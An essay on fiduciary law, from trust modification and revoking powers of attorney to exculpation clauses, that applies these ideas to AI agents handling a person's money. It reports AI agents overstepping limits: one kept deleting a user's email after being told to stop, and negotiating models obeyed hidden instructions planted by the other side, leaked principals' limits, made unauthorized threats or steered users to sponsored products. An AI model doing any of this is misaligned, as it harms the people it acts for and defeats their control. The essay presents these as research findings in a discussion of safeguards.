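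*The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code* (Newman, 2005) lists the court's power to modify a trust among the code's mandatory rules, so a settlor could not remove that power by including a clause saying that no court may ever change the terms.

Either the trustee or a beneficiary can apply to a court to change a trust, but their agreement may not be enough. In the Georgia case *Friedman et al. v. Teplis et al* (FindLaw), the trustees, settlors and beneficiaries all wanted a change because of unexpected circumstances. The court refused because the trustees had not produced clear and convincing evidence that the change was justified.

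### Pulitzer's newspapers

Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911, left shares in two newspaper companies in trust for his family. He let the trustees sell the shares in his St. Louis company but denied them any power to sell, "under any circumstances whatever", the shares in his New York company, which published the *World* and its sister papers. He urged his sons to preserve the *World*, for which he had sacrificed his "health and strength".

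By 1931 the New York papers were close to collapse. According to Judge Foley in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, they had lost an average of about $812,000 a year since 1926. They lost almost $2 million in 1930, even after saving $1.25 million, and were forecast to lose $2.5 million in 1931. The company's reserves would last no more than three months.

The trustees, Pulitzer's three sons, argued that the ban covered the shares and not the newspapers. Foley saw some support for this reading but preferred to allow a sale on the broader ground that a court can protect beneficiaries in an emergency even against an express ban. He concluded that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to provide a fair income for his children and to pass on the capital intact. He reasoned that a man of such business ability would not have wanted the papers to continue out of "mere vanity" until they went bankrupt.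 In a later decision on the same trust, Foley (1934) noted that an appeal court had affirmed this ruling.

Foley's account of Pulitzer's purpose is open to question. Pulitzer wrote that he had run the *World* "from motives higher than mere gain", and he had plainly thought about which shares the trustees could sell. But the decision does not depend on whether he meant to protect his family's money or the newspaper, because with three months of reserves left, the ban on selling could no longer protect either.

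Foley held that the losses gave the trustees a duty to act, but that they could not use "self-help" and needed a court to declare what they could do. But trustees do not have to wait until disaster is certain. In an earlier case, a will had forbidden the sale of certain securities unless they stopped producing income. Foley let the trustees sell sooner, because prices often fall well before the payments stop. The trustee of the furniture shares should therefore have applied to a court when the company's decline became clear, without waiting for the last dividend.

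The judge also kept his permission narrow. The sons wanted him to approve a particular contract to sell the papers, but he refused because his court had no power over the affairs of a company with other shareholders. The sons still had to weigh rival offers, including one from a group of veteran employees, with a trustee's care and loyalty. Permission to sell did not excuse them if they accepted a poor price. Independent scrutiny mattered because the sons themselves owned the rest of the company's shares. Of the 15 people in line to receive the capital, 14 were children, and two court guardians represented the group.

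### Beryl Buck's gift to Marin County

Beryl Buck of Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for the county's needy and for other charitable purposes there. The bequest was largely oil shares, which her estate valued at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. Shell bought the shares for $253 million in 1979. By 1987 the trust was worth about $450 million (Dale 1987, *The Buck Trust*), and Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

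The San Francisco Foundation, which decided how to spend the Buck Trust's income, served Marin and four other counties. In *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation recalls giving far more each year to Marin, the richest county, than to the other four combined. Its rules let it change a donor's restrictions without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members of its committee voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then asked a court to let it spend an unspecified share of the income in the other counties.

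The foundation argued in its petition that it was "impracticable" and "inefficient" to spend so much in Marin, a rich county, when its neighbors needed the money more. It did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs. A year earlier, the foundation's director had written that worthwhile requests exceeded the available income and would do so for at least five more years.

The judge, Homer Thompson, excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its Marin grants had been inefficient, so its staff had to find fault in court with grants it had praised. The recipients were furious. After almost six months of trial, the foundation dropped its petition and resigned. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees, which was more than the tax value of the shares when Buck died.

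Some groups that supported the change had not settled, so Thompson still had to rule on it. Tait quotes the decision: "Neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability". Nobody appealed, so the case shows only one trial judge's view.

Thompson set a sensible limit. Pulitzer's trustees could show that obeying the ban would soon destroy what it protected, while the foundation could show only that the money might do more good elsewhere, which is true of almost any gift. If that were enough, a court could redirect a gift meant for one village's library whenever someone found a poorer village.

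Buck's supporters and critics also disagreed about what she would have wanted. John Simon, a law professor, argued that donors usually spread larger gifts more widely, so she might have shared such an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbors. Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, said she would have kept the money in Marin whatever the amount, and Thompson agreed.

Reformers added "wasteful" to the cy-près test partly because of the case. Tait welcomes the change, but the foundation's petition might have failed even under the new test. According to the Restatement's comment on section 67, a merely "better use" does not make the original one wasteful, and the foundation's own director had said that Marin could use all the income. The trust for the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania looks like a stronger candidate for the new test. In 2000 it had almost $800 million of accumulated income for 1,163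 students.

Buck's will required the trustees to spend the money in Marin, but that spending could also help people elsewhere without any change to the will. In 1987 the court directed funds to three large projects in the county, including a center on aging whose research could help people anywhere. A trustee should look for a solution like this within the existing terms before asking a court to alter them.

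### How much control the dead should have

The argument for flexibility is that the dead cannot respond to events. Austin Scott, a leading scholar of trusts, wrote in 1917 that the material world is for the living, and that the law should therefore limit the power of the dead over property. The opposing argument is that people value the freedom to decide what happens to their own property. Newman cites Jonathan Macey's economic account of the dispute, in which rigid terms waste resources when conditions change, but interfering with them may weaken people's reasons to save.

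It is unclear how strongly flexibility would discourage donors. Dale knew of no data on the question. He suggested studying Britain, which greatly widened its cy-près power in 1960, to see whether giving had fallen.

A flexible rule also lets trustees present their own preferences as the settlor's. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that critics accused the San Francisco Foundation of trying to preserve its identity as a five-county organization. Its officials dismissed this as "paranoia" and said that Buck would have wanted the change. They may have been protecting the foundation's identity while sincerely believing what they said about Buck.

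Courts can also interpret the categories loosely. The art collector Albert Barnes required that the paintings in his gallery outside Philadelphia stay exactly where they were when he and his wife died. The gallery later ran short of money, and two charities offered $150 million if it moved into the city. A court allowed the move as a deviation from the terms. Tait approves of this flexibility, but she also quotes a complaint that a judge can choose the result by calling a change "administrative", which lets the judge apply the more liberal doctrine.

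These disputes support strictly separating the job of noticing that an instruction is obsolete from the job of deciding to change it. Trustees are often the first to notice, because they handle the property every day. But they may gain from a particular solution, so someone else should decide whether the instruction is really obsolete.

### When an AI agent finds an obsolete instruction

Suppose Ruth tells her AI agent, "Pay the $300 premium on my home insurance every month and never cancel the policy." She later moves into a care home, and the policy stops covering the house after it has been empty for 60 days. If the agent keeps paying, Ruth will spend $3,600 a year and have no insurance on a $400,000 house.

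The agent should work through the problem much as a court would:

1. Identify the purpose, which is to keep the house insured.
2. Show what has changed by attaching the clause about empty houses and the date Ruth moved.
3. Propose the smallest change that would work, such as adding empty-house cover from the same insurer for $80 a month.
4. Wait for Ruth to approve it.

The agent might calculate that Ruth would be better off selling the house and investing the money. That could be good advice, but like the foundation's petition, it would replace her aim with a supposedly better one. The agent should present it as a separate suggestion, not as a repair to her insurance instruction.

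Software can enforce the separation between noticing that an instruction is obsolete and changing it. The agent can have permission to read its standing instructions and propose changes, while only Ruth's login can approve them. Like Claire checking invoices, Ruth needs to see the policy itself and not only the agent's summary. Unlike a judge, who hears from people who oppose a change, Ruth may hear only from the agent that proposes it.

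Trust law needs these doctrines because a settlor who has died, like Pulitzer or Buck, can't be asked what they wanted. The comparison with trusts is weakest here, since Ruth can usually answer a message. Her agent therefore has little excuse for acting on a guess about her probable intention. It can also raise a problem much earlier than a trustee would go to court, because Ruth can answer a question in a minute, while a trial can cost millions. It should still ask only about changes that matter.

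If Ruth has lost capacity, Daniel can decide for her, guided by her known wishes. Her power of attorney should specify whether he may change the AI agent's instructions, just as he would need express authorization to amend a trust for her.

Sometimes nobody will answer in time. Ruth could prepare for this by letting the AI agent buy up to 30 days of temporary cover, for no more than $100, if the house is about to become uninsured and neither she nor Daniel has replied. The agent would leave the original instruction unchanged and tell them both what it had bought.

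Better wording would prevent many of these problems. Dale suggests that Buck's will could have said the Marin restriction applied whatever her estate was worth, or, more briefly, "I really mean it!" Ruth could write an instruction that would still make sense after she moved, such as "Keep the house fully insured for as long as I own it, even if it is empty."

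## Ending the authority and recovering losses

If Ruth no longer trusts the person who carries out her instructions, better instructions won't protect her. She needs to end that person's authority, warn everyone who might still rely on it, and recover whatever she has lost.

### How each kind of authority ends

Under section 110 of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, Ruth can revoke Daniel's authority at any time while she has capacity. His authority also ends if either of them dies, if he resigns or loses capacity, or when the terms of the document end it. A power to do one thing, such as sell a house, ends once Daniel has done it.

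A power of attorney lasts until something ends it, and its age alone doesn't make it invalid. Signing a new power doesn't cancel an old one unless the new document says so. If Ruth has already appointed Daniel and then appoints Claire without revoking Daniel's power, both can act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws chose this rule so that a principal could give a second agent a small job, such as signing the papers for a distant property, without accidentally dismissing the first.

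If Ruth had appointed a husband, his authority would end as soon as either of them filed for divorce, annulment or legal separation. More than 70 percent of the lawyers in NCCUSL's survey wanted a spouse's authority to end with the marriage. The act ends it earlier because a spouse may be tempted to misuse the power while the case is pending. A couple can opt out of this rule, as they might if they still trust each other and are divorcing only because one of them is gravely ill and needs public benefits.

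Daniel can resign by telling Ruth. If she has lost capacity, he must also notify her guardian, if she has one, and any co-agent or successor. If there are none, he must notify her caregiver, someone else with a real interest in her welfare, or a protective agency. This makes it less likely that her bills will go unpaid because everyone thinks he is still in charge.

Beneficiaries usually need a court to remove a trustee. Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code allows removal for reasons such as a serious breach of trust or a persistent failure to run the trust effectively. A removal case can take months. In Michigan, whose rules follow section 706, a court can suspend the trustee or order an accounting while it decides, according to Greenleaf Trust.

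A client can end an investment mandate by giving notice under the contract. If Ruth's contract requires 30 days' notice, it should also require the manager to stop new trades as soon as the notice arrives. Otherwise the manager could keep trading her $600,000 portfolio for another month.

### The hours before everyone knows

Suppose Ruth signs a letter at 9:00 revoking Daniel's power, and her bank learns of it at 15:00. At noon, Daniel uses the power to send $12,000 to a roofer. Under section 110(d), a revocation does not affect anyone who acts in good faith without actually knowing about it. The bank accepted the transfer in good faith, so the transfer binds Ruth.

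Daniel's liability depends on what he knew. If Ruth called him at 10:00, he knew his authority had ended and is liable for any loss. If her letter was still in the mail, he can rely on his old authority too, and owes her nothing as long as the roof needed repair and the price was fair. The same rule applies to death. If Ruth had died at 9:00 and the bank didn't know, the noon payment would bind her estate.

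The rule is hard on Ruth, but without it a careful bank would have to call her before every transfer to check that she had not just changed her mind. After she lost capacity, even a call could not confirm that.

If she suspects theft, she should therefore tell the bank before she tells Daniel. Only the knowledge of the employee handling the transaction counts, so she should ask for a block that every branch can see. Getting the original document back from Daniel would not be enough, because a photocopy generally has the same legal effect.

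### When Ruth can no longer revoke

If Ruth develops dementia, Daniel keeps his authority and she can no longer revoke it. Her simplest remedy disappears just when abuse becomes easiest.

Someone else then has to ask a court to appoint a conservator to manage Ruth's property. Under the earlier uniform act, the conservator could revoke Daniel's power just as Ruth could have. Section 108(b) of the current act makes Daniel accountable to the conservator, but in its standard version only the court can limit, suspend or end his authority. NCCUSL wanted to respect the principal's choice of agent and discourage relatives from seeking guardianship merely to override that choice.

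That is a sensible precaution against a jealous sister, but it leaves a dishonest son in place until the court acts. If Claire has evidence of theft, she should ask the court to suspend Daniel immediately, before the final hearing.

Ruth can prepare for this by nominating a conservator in the power of attorney. People typically nominate their agent, but if Ruth chose Daniel for both jobs, he would be answering to himself. She can also write her own test for ending his authority. For example, Daniel could cease to qualify as agent if her accountant certified that he had failed for 30 days to explain a difference of more than $5,000. Claire, as his successor, would then take over without a lawsuit and could show the bank the certificate.

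### Getting the money back

Section 117 requires an agent who violates the act to restore the principal's property to the value it would have had without the violation. The agent must also repay any of the principal's money that he spent on his own legal defense.

Suppose Daniel sells $30,000 of Ruth's share fund and keeps the money. By the time Claire finds out, the same holding would have been worth $33,000, so he owes Ruth $33,000. If he also spent $4,000 of her money on a lawyer, he owes $37,000.

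Ruth may recover more under other law. A fiduciary generally has to surrender any profit from a breach, even if the principal lost nothing. Tracing lets her claim whatever Daniel bought with her money, usually ahead of his other creditors. Legal fees aside, her best claim depends on what he did with the $30,000.

| What Daniel did with the money | Ruth's best claim | What she would probably recover |
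|---|---|---|
| Bought shares now worth $45,000 | The shares | $45,000 |
| Bought a car now worth $18,000, and can pay his debts | Her loss | $33,000 |
| Bought a car now worth $18,000, and is bankrupt | The car, plus a creditor's claim for the other $15,000 | $18,000, and perhaps a little more |
| Spent it on vacations, and is bankrupt | A creditor's claim for $33,000 | Little or nothing |

Early detection therefore matters more than the size of the claim. Ruth could probably recover the car if Daniel gave it to a friend, but not if he sold it at a fair price to a buyer who suspected nothing.

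Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, and a court may order a convicted agent to repay the money. But prosecutors have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, perhaps without Ruth's testimony, and she may not want her son to go to prison.

If she dies first, her claim passes to her estate, and her executor would normally pursue it. If she had made Daniel her executor, he would be responsible for pursuing the claim against himself.

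### Paula Armitage's farmland

Even a proven loss may be unrecoverable if the document contains an exculpation clause, which excuses a fiduciary in advance from liability for some breaches of duty. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Armitage v Nurse* (1997).

In 1984, when Paula Armitage was 17, a court approved a settlement that divided a family trust between her and her mother. Paula's share, farmland and £30,000, went into a new trust. Her trustees hired a company owned by her mother and grandmother to farm the land, although the settlement restricted using Paula's fund to benefit either woman. The trustees sold the land in 1987 for £299,000, £175,000 less than its 1984 valuation. The land her mother received had risen in value. Paula alleged that the trustees had failed to supervise the company or ask why her land had lost so much value.

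The settlement excused a trustee from any loss not caused by "his own actual fraud". Lord Justice Millett interpreted "actual fraud" as dishonesty, so the clause protected an honest trustee however "indolent, imprudent, lacking in diligence, negligent or wilful" he had been.

Paula argued that no clause could go so far. Millett agreed that trustees owe an "irreducible core of obligations", without which there is no trust. But he limited the core to acting honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, excluding skill, care and prudence. A trustee acts dishonestly if he knows that an act is against the beneficiaries' interests, or doesn't care whether it is, even if he gains nothing. Knowingly breaking the rules is not dishonest if he honestly believes it will help the beneficiaries.

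Millett accepted, however, that a trustee who used the clause to justify a careless plan would lose its protection, because he would be acting recklessly. The clause also covered only "loss or damage", so if a trustee had bought Paula's land for himself at a fair price, she could still have undone the sale without proving a loss.

Paula's claim, as written, fell within the clause because it did not clearly allege dishonesty. It accused the trustees of a policy "designed" to benefit her mother and grandmother, but Millett thought this might mean only that the policy was likely to benefit them. English courts require a clear allegation of fraud, and facts consistent with innocence are not enough. So an exculpation clause makes the beneficiary prove what the trustees were thinking, which is usually much harder than proving what they did.

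### Whether trustees should be able to exclude gross negligence

Millett allowed the clause to cover gross negligence because he thought gross negligence differed from ordinary negligence only in degree. He acknowledged a widespread view that such clauses had gone too far, especially for paid trustees who would never exclude liability for ordinary negligence in their other professional work. He left any change to Parliament. Jersey had already banned clauses that excuse a trustee's gross negligence.

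Law Journals' *Spread Trustee Company Ltd v Hutcheson & ors* explains that the Privy Council later took Millett's view of Guernsey law as it stood before legislation changed it. The beneficiaries in that case had claimed £53.5 million, including interest, from a professional trustee company.

Section 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code sets a similar limit in America. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Exculpation of trustee*, a clause is unenforceable if it excuses bad faith or reckless indifference to the purposes of the trust or the beneficiaries' interests. Section 115 of the power of attorney act sets almost the same limit for agents like Daniel. The Texas Property Code's *Exculpation of Trustee* is stricter, because a clause cannot excuse an intentional breach or let the trustee keep a profit from any breach.

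Suppose the trust company looking after Claire and Daniel's $500,000 leaves $100,000 uninvested for a year and loses $4,000 in interest. A clause could excuse the company if an employee forgot about the money, but not if Claire wrote three times and the manager ignored her because he didn't care what the delay cost her.

The Texas rule matters when the trustee means well. The trustee of the failing furniture company's shares might sell them, knowing that the trust bans it, in the hope of saving the children's money. If the shares then recovered, a clause like Paula's could protect an English trustee, but a Texas trustee might have to pay for the loss.

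The best argument for these clauses is that they protect decent people who do an unpleasant job without pay. NCCUSL suggests that they may discourage quarrelsome relatives from attacking an agent to get control of the principal's property. They can also help a relative with professional skills, whom a court would otherwise hold to a higher standard. Still, NCCUSL thinks they should be the exception.

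Principals may not know what they have agreed to. A speaker in the ACTEC Foundation's *Uses of Exculpatory Clauses in Wills and Trusts* believes that most lawyers who draft wills and trusts hardly ever discuss exculpatory clauses with their clients. Section 1008 partly addresses this by invalidating a clause that the trustee drafted or had drafted, unless the trustee proves that it was fair and that the settlor had adequate notice of it.

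A clause for Daniel, who works unpaid, is reasonable if Ruth understands it. A trust company has a much weaker case for one, because it charges for its skill and can insure itself against mistakes.

### Liability waivers in advisers' contracts

American investment advisers have less freedom to use such clauses with retail clients. In its interpretation of advisers' duties in the Federal Register (2019), the SEC saw "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser could properly use a waiver covering claims that a retail client cannot legally give up. Such a waiver can mislead because the client might believe it and never sue. Adding a sentence that preserves the client's legal rights generally does not solve this, since few clients know which rights those are.

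The SEC also quotes the Restatement of Agency on the difference between broad and specific consent. Someone who consents to one transaction can judge its risks, but someone who releases an agent from all fiduciary duties cannot foresee how the agent might exploit the release. Ruth can sensibly let Daniel invest $20,000 of her money in his business, but not agree in advance to every conflict of interest he may have.

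The SEC's *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026) applied this position to two related firms that managed about $527 million, mostly for retail clients. Their contracts excused the firms from liability for anything short of serious misconduct such as gross negligence. Until 2024, the contracts also required clients to cover losses the firms incurred by breaking the law, even intentionally. This term purported to make a client like Ruth pay a firm's costs if the firm stole from her and she sued.

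The contracts also let the firms transfer a client to another adviser without the client's consent, which federal law forbids. Even if Ruth had dismissed one manager, her firm could have transferred her account to another she didn't know.

The SEC found the waivers unlawful because they might mislead clients, without identifying anyone who had been misled. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, and one agreed to pay an $85,000 penalty. Akin Gump's *Hedge Clauses in Focus* notes that the settlement came when SEC enforcement was lower than usual. The SEC had brought a similar case against ClearPath Capital Partners in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Renewed Action on Hedge Clauses*.

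### Revoking an AI agent's access

To end an AI agent's authority, Ruth needs to cancel the credential the agent uses, and the bank has to start refusing it. She should not rely on telling the agent to stop, which Summer Yue tried without success while OpenClaw was deleting her email.

The knowledge rule has a parallel in software. Many services accept a signed token without contacting the company that issued it. If Ruth revokes access at 9:00, such a service may keep accepting the token until it expires. A 24-hour token issued at 8:00 would still work at noon, but a 15-minute token issued at 8:55 would stop working at 9:10. The agent would then need a new token, which the issuer would refuse to provide because it knows of the revocation.

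Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore recommend short-lived credentials that cover a single task and can be revoked in real time. A bank could get closest to real time by checking every token with the issuer, but then an outage at the issuer would stop Ruth's payments. Short-lived tokens are a good compromise, but an AI agent making one payment a second could still make 600 in the ten minutes after 9:00, so Ruth also needs a spending limit.

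Revocation also leaves earlier orders in place. The agent may have scheduled a transfer for Friday, or placed an order to buy shares if the price falls within the next 30 days. Canceling everything automatically could do harm, for example by stopping the $7,500 monthly payment to the care home. The bank and the broker should block new orders from the agent and send Ruth a list of those still open, so she can cancel or confirm each one.

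Copied credentials pose a problem familiar from paper powers of attorney. If Ruth gave the agent her password, deleting the app does not remove copies held on the provider's servers or by a thief. She has to change the password and end every open session. A bank can reduce this risk by tying each access token to a secret key that stays on one device, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere.

The agent may also have given part of its work to other AI agents. If each holds its own 24-hour token, canceling the main agent's token won't stop them. Their credentials should grant no wider powers than the main agent's, expire no later, and stop working when the main agent's are canceled.

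Daniel's durable power of attorney should not lapse, but an AI agent's permission is better set to expire by default. It could end every month unless Ruth renews it, or Daniel does after she loses capacity. This would also stop the agent from paying for magazine subscriptions years after Ruth's death.

A provider that plans to end the service should follow the rule for a resigning human agent. If Ruth has lost capacity, the provider should notify Daniel before her bills go unpaid, because a message to her inbox is not enough.

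Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a standard for credentials that expire and can be revoked. It would also have providers register with the Federal Trade Commission. But according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the draft doesn't require providers to use the standard. They suggest making its use a condition of registration, which would be easy to add while the bill is still a draft.

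### What a provider's terms leave Ruth

Consumer software contracts often cap the provider's liability at a small sum. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month for an AI agent, and the provider's terms limit any claim to the fees from the past 12 months. If the agent sends $20,000 to the wrong account, those terms would limit her claim against the provider to $240.

If the cause was an honest mistake by the provider's engineers, she could recover up to $240. That is a poor result, but a human agent with a broad exculpation clause would owe her nothing for an honest mistake.

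Suppose instead that the provider had known about the fault for months and didn't care whether users lost money. A human agent this indifferent would lose the protection of the clause and owe Ruth the full $20,000, but the provider would still rely on its $240 cap, and Ruth would have to find some other law to defeat it. Consumer law or fraud law might help her, depending on where she lives and what she can prove.

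A provider that favors a seller paying it commission may not even need the cap, because it may owe the user no duty of loyalty. The fiduciary floor stops a document from excusing disloyalty only where that duty exists. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that the common law would impose one on the companies that develop and offer AI agents, because agency law requires the user to have direct control over whoever acts for them. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting with sectors such as finance and health care.

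If the provider is a registered investment adviser, the SEC's position on waivers applies to its advisory contract with Ruth, but not to a contract for an assistant that only pays her bills.

Legislators could apply section 1008's rule on clauses drafted by the trustee to AI providers. Because providers write their own terms, each would have to prove that its cap was fair and that users had adequate notice of it. A $240 cap might be fair for an agent that books restaurant tables, but it would be much harder to defend for one that can move $20,000, particularly if the only evidence of notice was that Ruth had clicked "I agree".

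## Whether the safeguards work when the agent cannot be punished

If Daniel steals from Ruth, he may lose his money, reputation or liberty, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. Fiduciary law can allow agents broad discretion largely because it threatens to punish those who abuse that discretion. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that the law enforces loyalty through the agent's self-interest and so cannot enforce it in software.

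### What it takes to deter a theft

Suppose Daniel can take $10,000 from Ruth with a 20 percent chance of getting caught. If he cares only about money, the threat of punishment will stop him only if:

chance of getting caught × total loss if caught > gain from the theft

His total loss if caught therefore has to exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.2, or $50,000. Repaying the stolen money covers only a fifth of that. If repayment were the only consequence, stealing would still gain him $8,000 on average. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* requires little more than repayment, so most of the deterrence has to come from other consequences, such as going to prison or losing his job.

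Better monitoring makes a smaller penalty sufficient. If Daniel had an 80 percent chance of getting caught, any loss above $12,500 would be enough.

An AI agent has no assets, so it loses nothing by making a mistake, however good the monitoring is. Catching its mistakes is still useful because the provider can correct the fault in every copy of the software, but the provider needs a reason to do so. Developers penalize models during training by adjusting them away from responses that score badly. But that happens before a model handles Ruth's money, so it shapes the model's behavior in advance rather than deterring it with the threat of later punishment.

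The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that monitoring may fail along with incentives, because AI agents can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and for reasons nobody can interpret.

### Whether fear keeps people honest

This matters less if people behave well for reasons other than fear. Cheong and colleagues accept that morality plays a part, but emphasize what human agents stand to lose. A similar paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, goes further and claims that human agents do not comply out of altruism, but neither paper tests its claim.

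Fear of punishment alone probably doesn't explain Daniel's honesty. Surveys of older people suggest that most financial abuse never reaches the authorities, so a dishonest agent has a good chance of escaping punishment. Yet most agents appear to be honest. Some of them must be acting from conscience or affection, which the principal may have looked for when choosing them.

The research on American financial advisers also suggests that the choice of person matters. Advisers all face much the same penalties, yet those with a record of misconduct were far more likely than others to commit misconduct. The evidence is not conclusive, because they may also work for firms that supervise them less. The threat of punishment does little to deter advisers like the Canadians who bought the same poor funds as their clients, because they didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

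A court could measure the effect of fear more directly by telling a random half of its new guardians that an accountant will check their records every month, then auditing everyone after a year. If the guardians who expected checks had stolen less, fear of detection would explain the difference. It would be harder to separate the effect of conscience from that of good selection, because a careful principal chooses people who have a conscience.

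Giving an AI agent any discretion would be reckless if fear were the only thing keeping people honest. But if people are honest largely because of their character and because they were carefully selected, good training and testing might do the same for an agent. Ruth has known Daniel all his life, though, and cannot judge a model in the same way. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu 2026) cites trials at the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees did not notice the difference, so someone with more expertise has to test the models for them.

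### How models behave when they bargain for someone

Liu built such a test, called SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a model bargains for a simulated principal. It has 252 situations, including refund disputes, hospital bills and private sales. Each situation runs seven times, and the other side behaves differently each time. In one run it cooperates, in another it pretends an offer is about to expire, and in another it hides an instruction to the AI agent in its message.

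Suppose Ruth's AI agent is selling her car. She lets it accept $8,000 or more, tells it to ask her about offers between $7,000 and $8,000, and forbids any sale below $7,000. To achieve what Liu calls "faithful success", the agent must make a deal within these limits if one is possible and walk away if not. It must also get any approval it needs and keep her private information and her $7,000 limit secret.

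The other side follows fixed rules, so Liu could measure what a leak costs. If the AI agent reveals Ruth's limit, the buyer offers exactly $7,000 and goes no higher. A simple program written to bargain carefully achieved faithful success in 92 percent of the test scenarios and captured 70 percent of the possible gain on average. If Ruth could get at most $9,000, capturing 70 percent of the gain would mean selling for about $8,400. When Liu changed the program by adding one sentence that revealed the limit, the gain fell to zero, so Ruth would get only $7,000.

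All 17 language models in the test did worse than the careful program, with faithful success rates ranging from 6 to 75 percent.

| AI agent | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the principal's limit | Obeyed a hidden instruction, when there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92 percent | 82 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75 percent | 82 percent | 2 percent | 25 percent |
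| Qwen3.5-27B | 50 percent | 74 percent | 33 percent | 35 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38 percent | 53 percent | 18 percent | 30 percent |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6 percent | 44 percent | 80 percent | 40 percent |

The principal could learn little from a completed deal about whether the model had been faithful. Of the 13,755 deals the models made, 48 percent involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Even the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, breached a duty in 18 percent of its deals. In one billing dispute, it asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless the company agreed to at least $145, and the company settled at $145.

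The model gained nothing by revealing the limit. These failures look more like carelessness and gullibility than greed. A human agent might take more care for fear of losing the job, but a model needs better training or an external control.

Liu tried some remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to its instructions made no significant difference. Another set of instructions reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 percent. Separate code that checked binding steps stopped nearly all the unauthorized deals, much as a pre-trade check stops a forbidden order. The code did not stop the model from revealing secrets, because it did not check the messages.

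The results probably understate what the best current AI agents can do, because Liu did not test the leading commercial models and ran the tested models with extended reasoning off or set low. The scenarios are artificial, and each model attempted each one only once. The simulated opponent also exploits a leaked limit more aggressively than today's AI negotiators usually do, so a real leak might do less harm. Still, the test shows that a model can get its principal a deal while breaching the duties a human agent would owe.

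More capable models may still be disloyal if a company instructs them to be. Cheong and colleagues describe a study of 23 models, including leading ones, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Models even promoted payday loans when the operator instructed them to. A company that gives such instructions can be penalised financially, even though the agent itself cannot be punished.

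### Who could owe the duty instead

Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. An AI agent cannot agree to serve Ruth, own property or lose a license, so it cannot be her agent in the legal sense. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers the objection that software is a tool, like a hammer, and so cannot be a fiduciary. He answers that the companies that design and deploy the software could owe the fiduciary duty.

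The law already makes employers pay for some of their employees' wrongs. Cheong and colleagues doubt that courts could simply extend this rule to providers. To decide whether an employer is liable, a court may ask whether the employee was acting for personal reasons, and a program has none. But Cheong and colleagues accept the idea behind the rule, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

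The statutory duty of loyalty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose has at least four parts. Developers and the companies that deploy AI agents would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the AI agent, such as a referral fee from a mattress shop;
- prevent the AI agent from steering users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
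- use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

The duty would apply only while an AI agent acts for a user, and only to the task the user has delegated. A company could still profit from Ruth's subscription but could not secretly earn more by having its AI agent buy her a worse mattress.

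*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) bases the duty on what the provider has undertaken to do. If a provider designs an assistant to seem attentive to Ruth's interests, and she reasonably relies on it for months, the provider has in effect promised to act for her. Lange argues that this can create a fiduciary relationship even if the contract denies it. The provider would then owe her loyalty, care, good faith and candor. Candor would include warning her before a major change to the model, and care would include looking for harms that individual users cannot see.

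The two proposals would protect Ruth in different situations. If she used an AI agent once to buy a mattress, Genasci Smith and colleagues' statutory duty would apply, but Lange's duty might not, because she would not have relied on the provider for long. If an assistant advised her about money for a year but made no transactions, Lange's duty would probably apply and the statutory duty might not. The statutory duty would be easier to enforce, since a court would not have to decide whether a friendly tone amounted to a promise.

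Neither proposal requires proof that the software had a motive. Under Lange's account, a provider breaches its duty of loyalty if it puts its own interest in keeping users engaged ahead of the users' interests, even if nobody is harmed. Such a breach is easier to investigate than what a model "intended", because companies keep records of commissions and business targets.

### Several companies and their shareholders

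It may be unclear which company is responsible for an AI agent's mistake. One company may train the model, another may run it, and a third may build the agent that Ruth uses. If the agent overpays for her mattress, each company can blame another. Cheong and colleagues point out that without internal records, an outsider may be unable to tell poor testing from a deliberate decision.

Contracts can make this worse. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If a small company builds Ruth's AI agent on the provider's model and limits its own liability to $240, the provider has passed the risk to the small company, which has passed most of it to Ruth.

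The simplest solution is to make the company Ruth deals with responsible to her first, as European investment firms are for automated suitability assessments, and let it recover what it pays her from its suppliers. Cheong and colleagues also suggest shifting the burden of proof to the company when it controls the evidence, so that Ruth would not have to prove which line of code made her AI agent choose the wrong mattress.

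Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in 2019, after other scholars proposed treating digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users' data. They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. Lange notes that the critics also doubted whether anyone could enforce such duties at such a scale, and feared that calling companies fiduciaries would make stronger measures less likely.

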